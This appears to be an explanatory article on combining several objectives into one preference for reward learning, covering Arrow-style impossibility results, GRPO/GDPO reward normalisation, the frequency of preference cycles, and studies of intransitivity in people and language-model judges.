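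- Unanimity: if every feature ranks x above y, so does the result.
- Independence: the order of x and y in the result depends only on how each feature ranks x against y, and not on any other option.
- No deciding feature: there is no feature whose strict rankings the result always follows, whatever the other features show.

With three or more options, these conditions cannot all hold. The majority rule violates only the ranking condition, but anyone who uses this rule must look for something other than a single best gait, such as the minimax winner, which is a lottery over gaits. Giving one feature more than half the weight makes it a deciding feature.

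One step in the proof shows that if a feature overrides all the others once, it always does. Suppose the rule puts A above B because A is higher, although B is faster and more stable. Now take another gait D, and suppose it is lower, slower and less stable than B. By independence the rule still puts A above B, and by unanimity it puts B above D, so A is above D. This holds however speed and stability rank A against D, so by independence A comes above D whenever it is higher. The same reasoning extends this to every pair of gaits.

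It remains to find a feature that prevails against all the others, and the original three gaits supply one. If the result puts A above B, height has prevailed alone. If it puts B above A, consider C. Either C is above A, in which case stability has prevailed against height and speed, or A is at least as good as C. In that case B is above C, and speed has prevailed against height and stability. (If A and B tie, the proof needs a fourth gait, which comes up below.)

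*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to the people who rate a model's outputs and concludes that a voting rule that meets the other conditions must give one rater all decision-making authority. When the voters are features, a single feature determines the outcome.

### Does the theorem apply to fixed scores?

Arrow's proof considers what would happen if the voters had different rankings. This makes sense for people, who can change their minds. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected in the 1980s that it doesn't make sense for moral criteria, because each criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. The same seems true of a robot's features. If gait A has a height of 0.9 and gait B has 0.1, a rule for comparing them never needs to handle a case where B is higher.

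The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1967 that a theorem about varying rankings is irrelevant when the preferences to be combined are fixed. In response, several economists proved versions of the theorem for a single fixed set of rankings, starting in 1976. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives two with short proofs. Independence places no constraint when the rankings cannot vary, so these versions replace it with neutrality, which requires the same result for any two pairs of options on which the features line up in the same way. For three or more features, Feldman and Serrano also require that an option with at least as much support as a winner, and no more opposition, must win too. A feature that prevails alone on one pair then prevails on every pair, without any change of rankings.

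The rest of the argument works as before, except for ties. With only A, B and C, a rule could rank all three equal, since each pair splits the features two to one. Adding back A⁻, the slightly worse copy of A with scores (0.8, 0.4, 0.05), rules this out. Like A, A⁻ is higher than B but slower and less stable, so if A ties with B, neutrality requires A⁻ to tie with B too. By transitivity, A would then tie with A⁻, but unanimity puts A above A⁻. With these four gaits, the only rankings that meet the conditions are those determined by a single feature.

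Earlier versions needed far more options. Robert Pollak's 1979 version requires every possible pattern of rankings over three options to appear somewhere among the actual options. With three features and no ties, that means 36 patterns. A robot that could reach every combination of scores would satisfy this, but real robots may not, since a very fast gait may never be very stable. Feldman and Serrano require only patterns like Condorcet's, and only for groups of features that would otherwise jointly determine the overall preference. For two features, three trajectories are enough: one that beats another on both features, and a third that beats both of them on one feature and loses to both on the other. Almost any robot can produce these, since they require only two trajectories that trade one feature against the other and a copy of one of them that is slightly worse on both features.

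Majority rule can rank less varied sets of options without cycles. Feldman and Serrano give an example with three voters and four options in which it produces a proper ranking. If two of three equally weighted features always agree, majority rule ranks the options as those two do and never cycles.

The weak point of the reply is neutrality. Samuelson criticized it with an example in which 100 chocolates are divided between two people who each want as many as possible. If it is better to take one chocolate from the person who has all 100 and give it to the other, neutrality implies that it is better still to give the other person everything. With two features, a judge who accepts a loss of 0.01 in height for a gain of 0.5 in speed would also have to accept a loss of 0.5 in height for a gain of 0.01 in speed.

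Feldman and Serrano answer that neutrality holds for any procedure, including majority voting, that counts who is for and against without weighing how strongly. This is true, but it limits what their theorems show about features. The theorems still apply to a rule that only counts which features favour which option, even if the scores are fixed. They do not apply to a rule that uses the sizes of the differences, because such a rule need not be neutral.

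### Exchange rates and grades

Knowing the size of the difference in each feature helps only if the judge can compare those sizes across features. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when a rule can use how strongly each person prefers one option to another but cannot compare those strengths between people. The same is true of features in different units, such as height in metres and speed in metres per second, when there is no way to compare them. A weighted sum avoids the impossibility because its weights set how much height is worth a given amount of speed.

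A designer who adds the scores without weights still chooses an exchange rate between the features, because the units set it. The three gaits tie at 1.5 when their scores are added without weights. If the designer changes the unit of speed so that every speed score doubles, B gets 2.4, A gets 2.0 and C gets 1.6.

Discounting can make the rate of exchange between objectives harder to fix. Suppose a designer gives speed a discount factor of 0.9 and stability one of 0.5, with equal weight at the start. Five steps ahead, speed counts for 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and stability for 0.5⁵ = 0.03, so speed weighs about 19 times as much. If the robot restarts its discounting when it gets there, it would weigh the two equally again and might abandon its plan. To stick to the plan, it has to remember how much time has passed, so its reward cannot be Markov, meaning dependent only on the current state and action.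 Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves an impossibility theorem for combining such objectives when every discount factor is a constant. If the objectives share one discount factor, a Markov reward can combine them. Pitis adds that earlier work on merging tasks had assumed equal discounting without justification.

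Grading features requires less of a judge than setting exchange rates between them. Suppose the judge rates every gait on every feature as poor, fair, good or excellent, and ranks the gaits by their median grade. The judge has to decide what speed is as good as a given height, but not how many small gains in speed make up for a large loss of height. The ranking cannot cycle, because each gait gets its grade independently of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that median grading with an odd number of voters (here, features) meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem had left out voting of this kind. But the grades must mean the same thing for every voter. If voters' standards for "good" can differ greatly, a result similar to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies.

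The median also ignores how far the other scores lie above or below it. When the scores are used as grades, (0.51, 0.51, 0.1) still beats (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), as it does under the majority rule, even though its third score is much lower.

### Scores that depend on the other options

Another way to avoid exchange rates is to score options by their rank on each feature, as the Borda count, a voting rule, does. Among four gaits, the best on a feature gets 3 points, the next 2, then 1 and 0. The totals always give a ranking, but they violate independence because adding or removing one gait can change the order of two others.

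With A, B, C and A⁻, the Borda totals are 6, 5, 4 and 3, so A beats B. Replacing A⁻ with B⁻ = (0.05, 0.8, 0.4), a slightly worse copy of B, gives B 6 points and A only 4, even though neither A nor B has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this weakness especially relevant to language models, which tend to produce many slightly reworded versions of the same answer.

A similar problem affects Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers now use to train language models on several rewards at once. The model produces a group of outputs for one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The simplest way to handle several rewards is to add them up before this calculation. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes a system for turning symbolic music into programs, points out that a reward with high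 variance within the group can then dominate the others, whatever weights the designer intended.

*GDPO* (2026) therefore normalises each reward separately before adding. If rₖ(x) is the k-th reward of output x, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward in the group, the total is

Σ (rₖ(x) − μₖ) / σₖ

Two outputs can each be scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If the first output scores 0 on both and the second scores 1 on only one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second output scores 1 on both. GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. In a tool-calling task, GDPO also improved both the format and the correctness of the calls more than GRPO did.

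The comparison between two outputs now depends on the rest of the group, however. The table below applies the formula to gaits A and B together with different third gaits:

| Third gait | σ for height | σ for speed and for stability | Total of A minus total of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.9), which is C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.23 | −1.46 |
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

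A and B tie in the first group, B wins in the second and A wins in the third. In the second group, the gaits differ less in speed and stability, so B's advantages on those features count for more.

In a group of two, the formula reduces to majority rule. The standard deviation of two numbers is proportional to the gap between them, so dividing by it makes every gap the same size and leaves only which gait is better on each feature. Compared in pairs, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. In a larger group, the sizes of the gaps matter again, and no cycle can appear within the group because every member has a single total. *Decomposer* describes a final normalisation across the whole batch, which changes the scale of the totals but not their order.

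Ecoffet and Lehman met the same difficulty in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), where they let objectives vote. Their agent is unsure which of several moral theories is right, and each theory has its own estimate of how good every action is. They first tried Nash voting, in which the theories vote tactically, but it sometimes ignored the stakes and failed to choose compromises. They then tried variance voting, which divides each theory's estimates by a measure of how much they vary across the situations the agent encounters. Variance voting always respects unanimous preferences, but they show a particularly problematic case in which it violates independence. They note that, for given weights, learning the theories' estimates separately amounts to learning a single estimate from a weighted sum of rewards. So variance voting also relies on exchange rates, but it derives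 them from the spread of the estimates, which a new option can change. Shelton had already proposed an algorithm for balancing several sources of reward in 2000 and tested it in simulated environments.

### A deciding feature or a narrower set of behaviours

A designer can also accept a deciding feature, as in the plain lexicographic order. This needs no exchange rate, but the smallest advantage on the first feature outweighs any advantage on the others. It also doesn't guarantee that a reward function exists, as the example of maximising height with speed as the tie-breaker showed. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) proves that no scalar Markov reward can express a lexicographic objective, except in degenerate cases such as when the lower-priority rewards merely repeat or reverse the first one. The same result holds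 for judging a policy by whichever objective it does worst on.

A designer can also keep the majority rule and restrict the options. Suppose a robot can vary only the length of its stride. Short strides are the most stable, long ones are the fastest, and medium ones keep the robot's body highest. Each feature then has a best stride and gets worse as the stride moves away from it in either direction. In 1948, the economist Duncan Black proved that majority voting among an odd number of such "single-peaked" rankings always gives a ranking without cycles. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which here is the best stride for height.

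The three gaits do not fit this pattern, which would require one of them to lie in the middle and not be the worst on any feature. A is the least stable, B the lowest and C the slowest. A designer could rule out such cases for a robot with one adjustable setting, but a learning agent that controls many joints can move them in many combinations, and during training it may discover trajectories that nobody considered when choosing the rule.

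### Leaving some pairs incomparable

The remaining option is to leave some pairs undecided. A judge who prefers one option to another only when it Pareto-dominates the other never produces a cycle. But if the judge calls all other pairs ties, the ties are not transitive, because A ties with B and B ties with A⁻, but A beats A⁻. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) treats this mixing of ties with incomparable pairs as a minor issue in its method for turning several objectives into preferences.

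Even with such ties allowed, the options are limited. In 1969, Allan Gibbard proved that if only strict preferences have to be transitive and Arrow's other conditions stay in place, the result is always an oligarchy. This is a group of voters who get their way whenever they all agree, and each of them can block any strict preference that goes against their own. Under Pareto dominance, every feature belongs to this group, so a tiny loss on one feature is enough to stop an option from being preferred, however much it gains on the others.

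*A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) requires preferences between trajectories to be transitive but not complete, so two trajectories can be incomparable without being tied. Such preferences can be represented by giving each trajectory a vector of numbers, so that one trajectory is at least as good as another exactly when none of its numbers is lower. The vector need not have one number for each feature the judge considered. For example, if A, B and C are mutually incomparable, the vectors (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) represent this with two numbers each instead of three. Finding the fewest numbers that suffice is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases. The paper gives a faster method that may use more numbers than necessary, up to the size of the largest set of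 mutually incomparable trajectories.

Their later work turns this into a way of learning from people. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a person label a pair of trajectories in four ways: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Christiano and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers, but here they show where the objectives conflict. The model extends Bradley–Terry by giving each label a score. If δ is the list of differences between the two trajectories on d objectives, the scores are

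- first better: half the sum of δ
- second better: minus half the sum of δ
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β

where α, β and γ are numbers that describe the person. The probability of each label is proportional to the exponential of its score.

For example, with the gaits' scores multiplied by 10 and α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the differences between A and B are 8, −4 and −4. They add up to 0 but have a wide spread, so the label "incomparable" gets a score of 9.8 and a probability above 99.9%. The differences between A and A⁻ are 1, 1 and 0.5. For this pair, "A is better" is the most likely label at 44%, followed by "equal" at 34% and "incomparable" at 19%.

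This model is harder to fit than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four labels sensibly has a loss function that is convex in the differences. Fitting can therefore get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one, which cannot happen with a convex loss. The difficulty arises because two incomparable trajectories remain incomparable when they swap places. The designer also has to know the number of objectives in advance.

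Even a perfect fit only narrows the choice to the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If the original gaits are the only options, this set is A, B and C. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* points out that in larger problems, the number of Pareto-optimal policies can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. An algorithm can return a smaller set that comes within a chosen percentage of every policy on the front, or ask an expert to compare candidates until one remains. The expert still has to decide how much height to give up for speed, but only among behaviours that the robot can produce.

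## How often preferences over several features cycle

The scores of gaits A, B and C are invented, so the cycle among them does not show how common such cycles are. Their frequency depends on the number of features and trajectories, how the features trade off against each other, and how people and models compare trajectories in practice.

### Random rankings

Suppose three equally weighted features each rank three trajectories independently and at random, without ties. Each feature can rank them in 6 ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings.

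One of the two possible cycles is A over C, C over B and B over A. Each feature's ranking can match at most two of these three preferences. The cycle occurs only if each preference matches at least two of the three rankings, which takes at least six matches in all. Every ranking must therefore match exactly two preferences, and each must miss a different one. The missed preferences can be assigned to the features in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The reverse cycle adds another 6, so 12 of the 216 patterns cycle, or 1 in 18 (5.6%).

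More features make cycles more common, but not by much. The chance is 6.9% with five features and 7.5% with seven. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud worked out in 1952 that with very many it approaches

1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%

If a separate coin flip decided each pair, 2 of the 8 possible outcomes (25%) would be cycles. The figure is lower here because each feature's ranking is transitive. If A beats C and C beats B, many features must have A above C or C above B, which makes A more likely to beat B too.

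The number of trajectories matters far more. With three features and random rankings, the chance that no trajectory beats all the others is:

| Trajectories | Chance that none beats all the others |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 16.0% |
| 100 | about 74% |
| 1,000 | about 91% |

The chance that no trajectory beats all the others tends to one as the number of trajectories m grows. A trajectory in the top fraction v on every feature loses to a random rival if the rival is ahead on at least two of the three features, which has a chance of about 3v² when v is small. The trajectory is likely to beat all m rivals only if this chance is around 1/m or less, so v can be at most about 1/√m. The expected number of trajectories in the top 1/√m on all three features is only m × (1/√m)³ = 1/√m. A trajectory could also win by being almost the best on two features and poor on the third, but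 this is rarer still. A more exact calculation gives a chance of about 2.8/√m that some trajectory beats all the others.

If no trajectory beats all the others and there are no ties, there must be a cycle. Every trajectory is then beaten by some other, so a path can always move from one trajectory to another that beats it. With finitely many trajectories, the path eventually returns to one it has already visited. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) states this result for responses from a language model and adds that the converse is false, since one response can beat all the others while some of those others form a cycle. The chance of a cycle somewhere is therefore higher than the figures in the table.

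The same arithmetic applies to people who each have their own ranking. If the rankings are random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. With three responses, the chance levels off at 8.8% as annotators are added. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites earlier work for the claim that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but this is not right for random rankings of a fixed set of responses.

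### Trade-offs between features

Real features are rarely independent. For example, a robot that moves faster may be less stable. In the extreme case, the three scores of every trajectory add up to a fixed total, say 1, and the robot can divide this total among the features in any way.

Every trajectory then loses to another in which a little of the score is moved from one feature to the other two. For example, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) beats (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) because it is worse on height but better on speed and stability. This is always possible because at least one score is above zero. The same holds with unequal weights, as long as no feature has half the total weight or more.

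Two more moves lead back to the start:

- (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) beats (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) on speed and stability.
- (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) beats (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) on height and stability.
- (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) beats (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) on height and speed.

Trade-offs also make cycles more common among trajectories picked at random. If the scores are normally distributed but always add up to the same total, about 22% of triples cycle, which is four times the figure for independent features and close to the 25% for coin flips. When the features tend to agree, cycles are rarer, because a trajectory that is good on one feature is usually good on the others too.

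Language models provide an example with real measurements. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, applied the majority rule to HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests models on questions in 57 subjects and records other metrics besides accuracy. In formal logic, they found this cycle:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
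| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 form a cycle if, in each pair, the preferred model is the one that wins on more of three features: accuracy, time and answer length. Less time and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. GPT-4 is the most accurate of the three but also the slowest.

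Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. A subject counts if any three models cycle on any three of the metrics they searched, so a high rate is not surprising. The benchmark covers 23 models, which form 1,771 sets of three, and about 98 of these sets would cycle if three metrics ranked the models at random. The six subjects with no cycle are therefore more surprising. Gordienko and colleagues also tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics for single-peaked rankings, the pattern that rules out majority cycles when the number of voters is odd. In 1,426 of these combinations, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. Rankings by real metrics can thus be much more orderly than random rankings, though this depends on which models and metrics the benchmark includes.

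### Enough features can produce any pattern

With enough features, the majority rule can produce any pattern of preferences over a set of trajectories, as David McGarvey proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953). Three features are not enough to do this for a large set of trajectories.

His construction adds two features for each pair of trajectories. To make A beat B, the first feature ranks A, then B, then all the others in some order. The second ranks the others in the reverse order, then A, then B. Both features rank A above B, but they rank every other pair in opposite orders, so they cancel out when the votes on those pairs are counted. Repeating this for every pair gives each pair its desired winner.

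For m trajectories, this takes m(m − 1) features, or 90 for ten trajectories. Richard Stearns showed in 1959 that about m + 2 features are always enough, and Paul Erdős and Leo Moser reduced this in 1964 to the order of m/log m.

By McGarvey's theorem, majority vote over some list of equally weighted features can reproduce any set of pairwise preferences, so a cycle alone does not show that a judge was counting features. To test this, an experimenter has to fix the features beforehand and predict which way the cycle will go.

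### May's marriage partners

May did this in his 1954 paper. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, described as follows:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

The students saw the three pairs at different times, labelled with randomly chosen letters, and had to pick one partner from each pair. A student following the majority rule would pick x over y, y over z, and z over x.

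Seventeen students (27%) gave these answers, and none gave the reverse cycle. The other 45 had transitive preferences. Of these, 21 ranked the partners by intelligence, 12 by looks, and none by wealth. The pooled votes also form a cycle, with x beating y by 39 to 23, y beating z by 57 to 5, and z beating x by 33 to 29.

That all 17 cycles went the predicted way looks like strong evidence that these students counted features. But each student answered each question only once, and the totals alone could explain the result. Suppose that nobody had stable preferences and that each answer was an independent random draw, with the same odds for every student as in the pooled votes. The expected number of students with the predicted cycle would then be

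62 × (39/62) × (57/62) × (33/62) ≈ 19

and the expected number with the reverse cycle would be about 1. May found 17 and 0. His data therefore fit 17 students with firmly cyclic preferences, but they fit a group of students who hesitated over each pair just as well. Only repeated questions could tell these apart.

### Tversky's gambles and applicants

Tversky repeated his questions many times. The first experiment in his 1969 paper used five gambles. The first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the shaded part of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win.

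Tversky expected people to follow a lexicographic semiorder, choosing the gamble with the larger prize unless the chances of winning clearly differed. They would then prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on, but the last to the first.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who showed some sign of this pattern and asked them to choose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. For six of the eight, the choices they made more often in each pair were intransitive in the predicted direction.

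In the second experiment, students acted as a college admissions committee and compared applicants who had scores for intelligence, emotional stability and social skill. The more intelligent applicants scored lower on the other two. Tversky again screened the participants, and the 15 he kept out of 36 showed the predicted pattern as a group. His instructions may have helped produce this pattern, because they told the students that intelligence mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to telling them to ignore small differences in intelligence.

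Tversky selected eight of 18 participants because they already seemed likely to cycle, so his experiments show that some people cycle under favourable conditions, but not how many. The six who cycled are better counted out of 18 than out of eight, and even six may be too high. Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical Issues in Measurement*, found an error in the statistical test and concluded that only one of the eight departed significantly from weak stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that someone who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time.

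### Changing minds or cyclic preferences

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raise the more basic objection that even a clear violation of this condition does not show that anyone has cyclic preferences. They suppose that a person always has a transitive ranking in mind, but that the ranking changes from one moment to the next.

Suppose someone comparing the three gaits considers only height a third of the time, only stability a third of the time, and only speed the rest of the time. Like a group of three raters who each look at one feature, this person chooses A over C, C over B, and B over A, each two times out of three. The choices they make more often form a cycle, although their preferences at any given moment do not.

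This explanation has testable limits. Every ranking of the gaits agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over C", "C over B" and "B over A". However often a person's ranking changes, the probabilities must therefore satisfy

1 ≤ P(A, C) + P(C, B) + P(B, A) ≤ 2

In the example, the sum is exactly 2. Someone who chose each winner 70% of the time would have a sum of 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce. For up to five options, a mixture of strict rankings can produce a set of choice probabilities if and only if every triple meets conditions of this kind, so checking every triple is a complete test for Tversky's five gambles.

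Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the results are consistent with changing but transitive preferences. May's pooled votes are a borderline case. The vote shares around the cycle sum to (39 + 57 + 33)/62 = 2.08, slightly above the maximum of 2 for a mixture of rankings, but the excess is smaller than one standard error.

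Michael Birnbaum replied in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) that the test is too easy to pass. It uses only the overall frequency of each choice and assumes that repeated answers are independent. A person who follows one cycle in half the sessions and the reverse cycle in the others would choose each gait half the time in every pair. The sum would be 1.5, well within the limits, although this person never has a transitive preference. To detect such cases, an experimenter has to check whether each person's whole pattern of answers repeats when the same questions are asked again.

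Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) used gambles like Tversky's without selecting participants in advance, and found that very few people were systematically intransitive. Birnbaum and Schmidt estimated how often people make errors from how often they changed their answer to a repeated question, and also found that very few people repeated an intransitive pattern.

The two sides disagree about the right test but largely agree that few people have stable cycles when they choose between gambles. This is not strong evidence about May's case, in which three features rank the options differently and no option is clearly better. A gamble with one prize has only two features, the chance and the prize, and the majority rule cannot cycle with only two features.

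The dispute matters less to someone fitting a reward function than to a psychologist, because a person whose ranking keeps changing and a person who chooses whichever option is better on more features can produce the same cyclic choice frequencies. No scalar reward matches those frequencies.

### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a language model, instead of a person, which of two texts is better. They use the answers to rank other models and as training data. A model can compare thousands of pairs, so cycles are easier to count in models than in people. If the model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three texts would form a cycle.

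The measurements cover several kinds of text. Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare article summaries in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used answers to the varied instructions of AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) took its answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset for training models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers and reports how often model judges cycle on such answers. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a judge called JEV on every pair from a set of 80 responses.

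| Work | Judge | Question | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | which response wins | 0.8% of triples |
| Gupta and Kumar | four models | which summary is better on one named criterion | 0.8% to 4.1% of triples |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | which answer is better overall | 0.2% to 2.9% of instructions |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3 (70B and 8B) | which answer is better overall | 7.6% and 10.8% of samples |
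| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3 (70B and 8B) | which answer follows the instructions better | 6.0% and 8.5% of samples |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o, Llama-4, Gemini-2.5 | which long answer is better | 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3% |

Each figure in the table is for a single judge, not a pool of judges. All are below 25%, most of them far below. The figures use different denominators, texts, and treatments of ties, so they do not show that one judge is more consistent than another.

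The treatment of ties can matter more than the choice of judge. In their main analysis, Xu and colleagues treat two answers as tied when the judge gives a probability between 0.475 and 0.525 that one is better. They count every intransitive pattern, including two ties and one strict preference. This raises the intransitivity rate to between 4.0% and 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo, and from at most 2.0% to more than 20% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older judge. Most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's intransitive patterns involve ties because it is close to undecided on a large share of pairs after averaging over both orders of the answers.

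### Excluding noise and order effects

Model judges often favour the first or the second text they are shown, which can create cycles regardless of what the texts say. Xu and colleagues therefore presented every pair twice in each order and averaged the results. They also separated out the instructions on which GPT-4-Turbo picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs.

In the most closely matched set of three models, the winner did not depend on the order of the answers for 217 of about 805 instructions, and only one of these had a cycle (0.5%). The other instructions, where the order could change the winner, had 22 cycles (3.7%). Cycles were also rarer when the models differed more in quality. The share of all instructions with a cycle fell from 2.9% in the closely matched set to 0.2% when there was a large gap between each model and the next.

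*JEV versus LLMs* found that order effects were more common when JEV was less certain. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 37% of pairs when JEV gave its choice a probability below one half, in 1.4% when the probability was between 0.70 and 0.85, and in none when it was above 0.95. JEV was also more consistent about the direction of a preference than about its strength. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 98.4% of the ordered triples tested. Strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the choice of x over z to be at least as probable as the choices of x over y and y over z, held in 80.2%.

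Gupta and Kumar asked about each pair three times, so they could not have shown its two orders equally often. They stress that between 33% and 67% of the articles had at least one cycle, even though few triples cycled overall. A low rate can produce this result because eight summaries per article form 56 triples, so an average rate of 2% means about one cycle per article. The worst article is more striking because Mistral-Small's judgements of coherence there contained 17 cycles. Random choices would give 14 on average, and the maximum for eight summaries is 20.

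### Do several criteria cause the cycles?

Gupta and Kumar's model judges cycled even when they compared summaries on a single criterion, whether coherence, consistency, fluency or relevance. Fluency, on which the summaries hardly differ, often produced cycles in the largest share of articles. This suggests that the cycles come more from near ties and unreliable answers than from conflict between features, although a criterion such as coherence could itself have several parts.

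In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, the same judges answered both an overall question and one about following instructions, which allows a more direct comparison. Narrowing the question reduced the share of intransitive samples from 10.8% to 8.5% for the smaller model and from 7.6% to 6.0% for the larger. If the whole difference is due to the extra criteria in the overall question, those criteria account for about a fifth of the intransitive samples.

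Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo an explicit checklist of criteria for each instruction. The checklist alone left the number of cycles unchanged at 23. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised it to 47, and reasoning with the checklist raised it to 52. With both, 5 of the 268 instructions with consistent answers in both orders had a cycle (1.9%), compared with 1 of 217 for the plain question. These five are the best candidates for cycles caused by conflicting criteria, but they are too few to support much of a conclusion. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges may have hidden criteria that work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are close in quality.

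Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain inconsistencies in language models' preferences in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven openly available models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person should be sacrificed in a runaway-car dilemma, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording and the order of the items and sampled repeated answers to each version.

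They measured how far the probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared this with simulated judges that had a single ranking plus random noise. The real shortfall was significantly larger for every model and task, even with the wording and order held fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 to 0.09 on the probability scale. But a violation of the strong condition isn't necessarily a cycle. If a judge chooses x over y and y over z 90% of the time but x over z only 80% of the time, the condition fails even though the order x, y, z is clear.

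In one example, GPT-OSS 20B's preferences formed a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Models can also be inconsistent when only one feature matters. In the city task, where the only feature is population and there is a right answer, DeepSeek-R1 14B violated the strong condition in 42% of cases, compared with 12% for Gemma 4 31B.

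Chawla and colleagues propose that the models switch between several transitive rankings, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober propose for people. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to almost 5. Chawla and colleagues mention comparison on several features as another possible cause but do not fit a model of it. Choice frequencies alone might not distinguish the two explanations. For example, a judge who switches between ranking by height, by speed and by stability gives the same frequencies as one who picks a feature at random for each comparison.

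### Pooled judges and training data

Pooling preferences can create cycles even when every judge is transitive, as Condorcet found, but it can also remove them. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models by averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, and none of the 1,140 sets of three models formed a cycle. When they instead used a single answer in a random order for each comparison, one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. They pooled over instructions, not over judges with different values.

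Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to pooled votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, and estimated about 2.6 effective rankings. This is evidence that the voters disagree in a structured way, but it does not measure how often their pooled preferences cycle, and the fitted rankings may not match actual groups of people.

Preference data for training language models are harder to check for cycles. A cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a comparison of every pair, so a dataset with two responses per prompt cannot contain one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean such data, lists three common sources of cycles: near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several defensible best answers, and groups of annotators with conflicting preferences. Cycles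 from near ties are mostly noise, those from subjective tasks can arise in a single judge with several criteria, and those from conflicting groups come from pooling their preferences.

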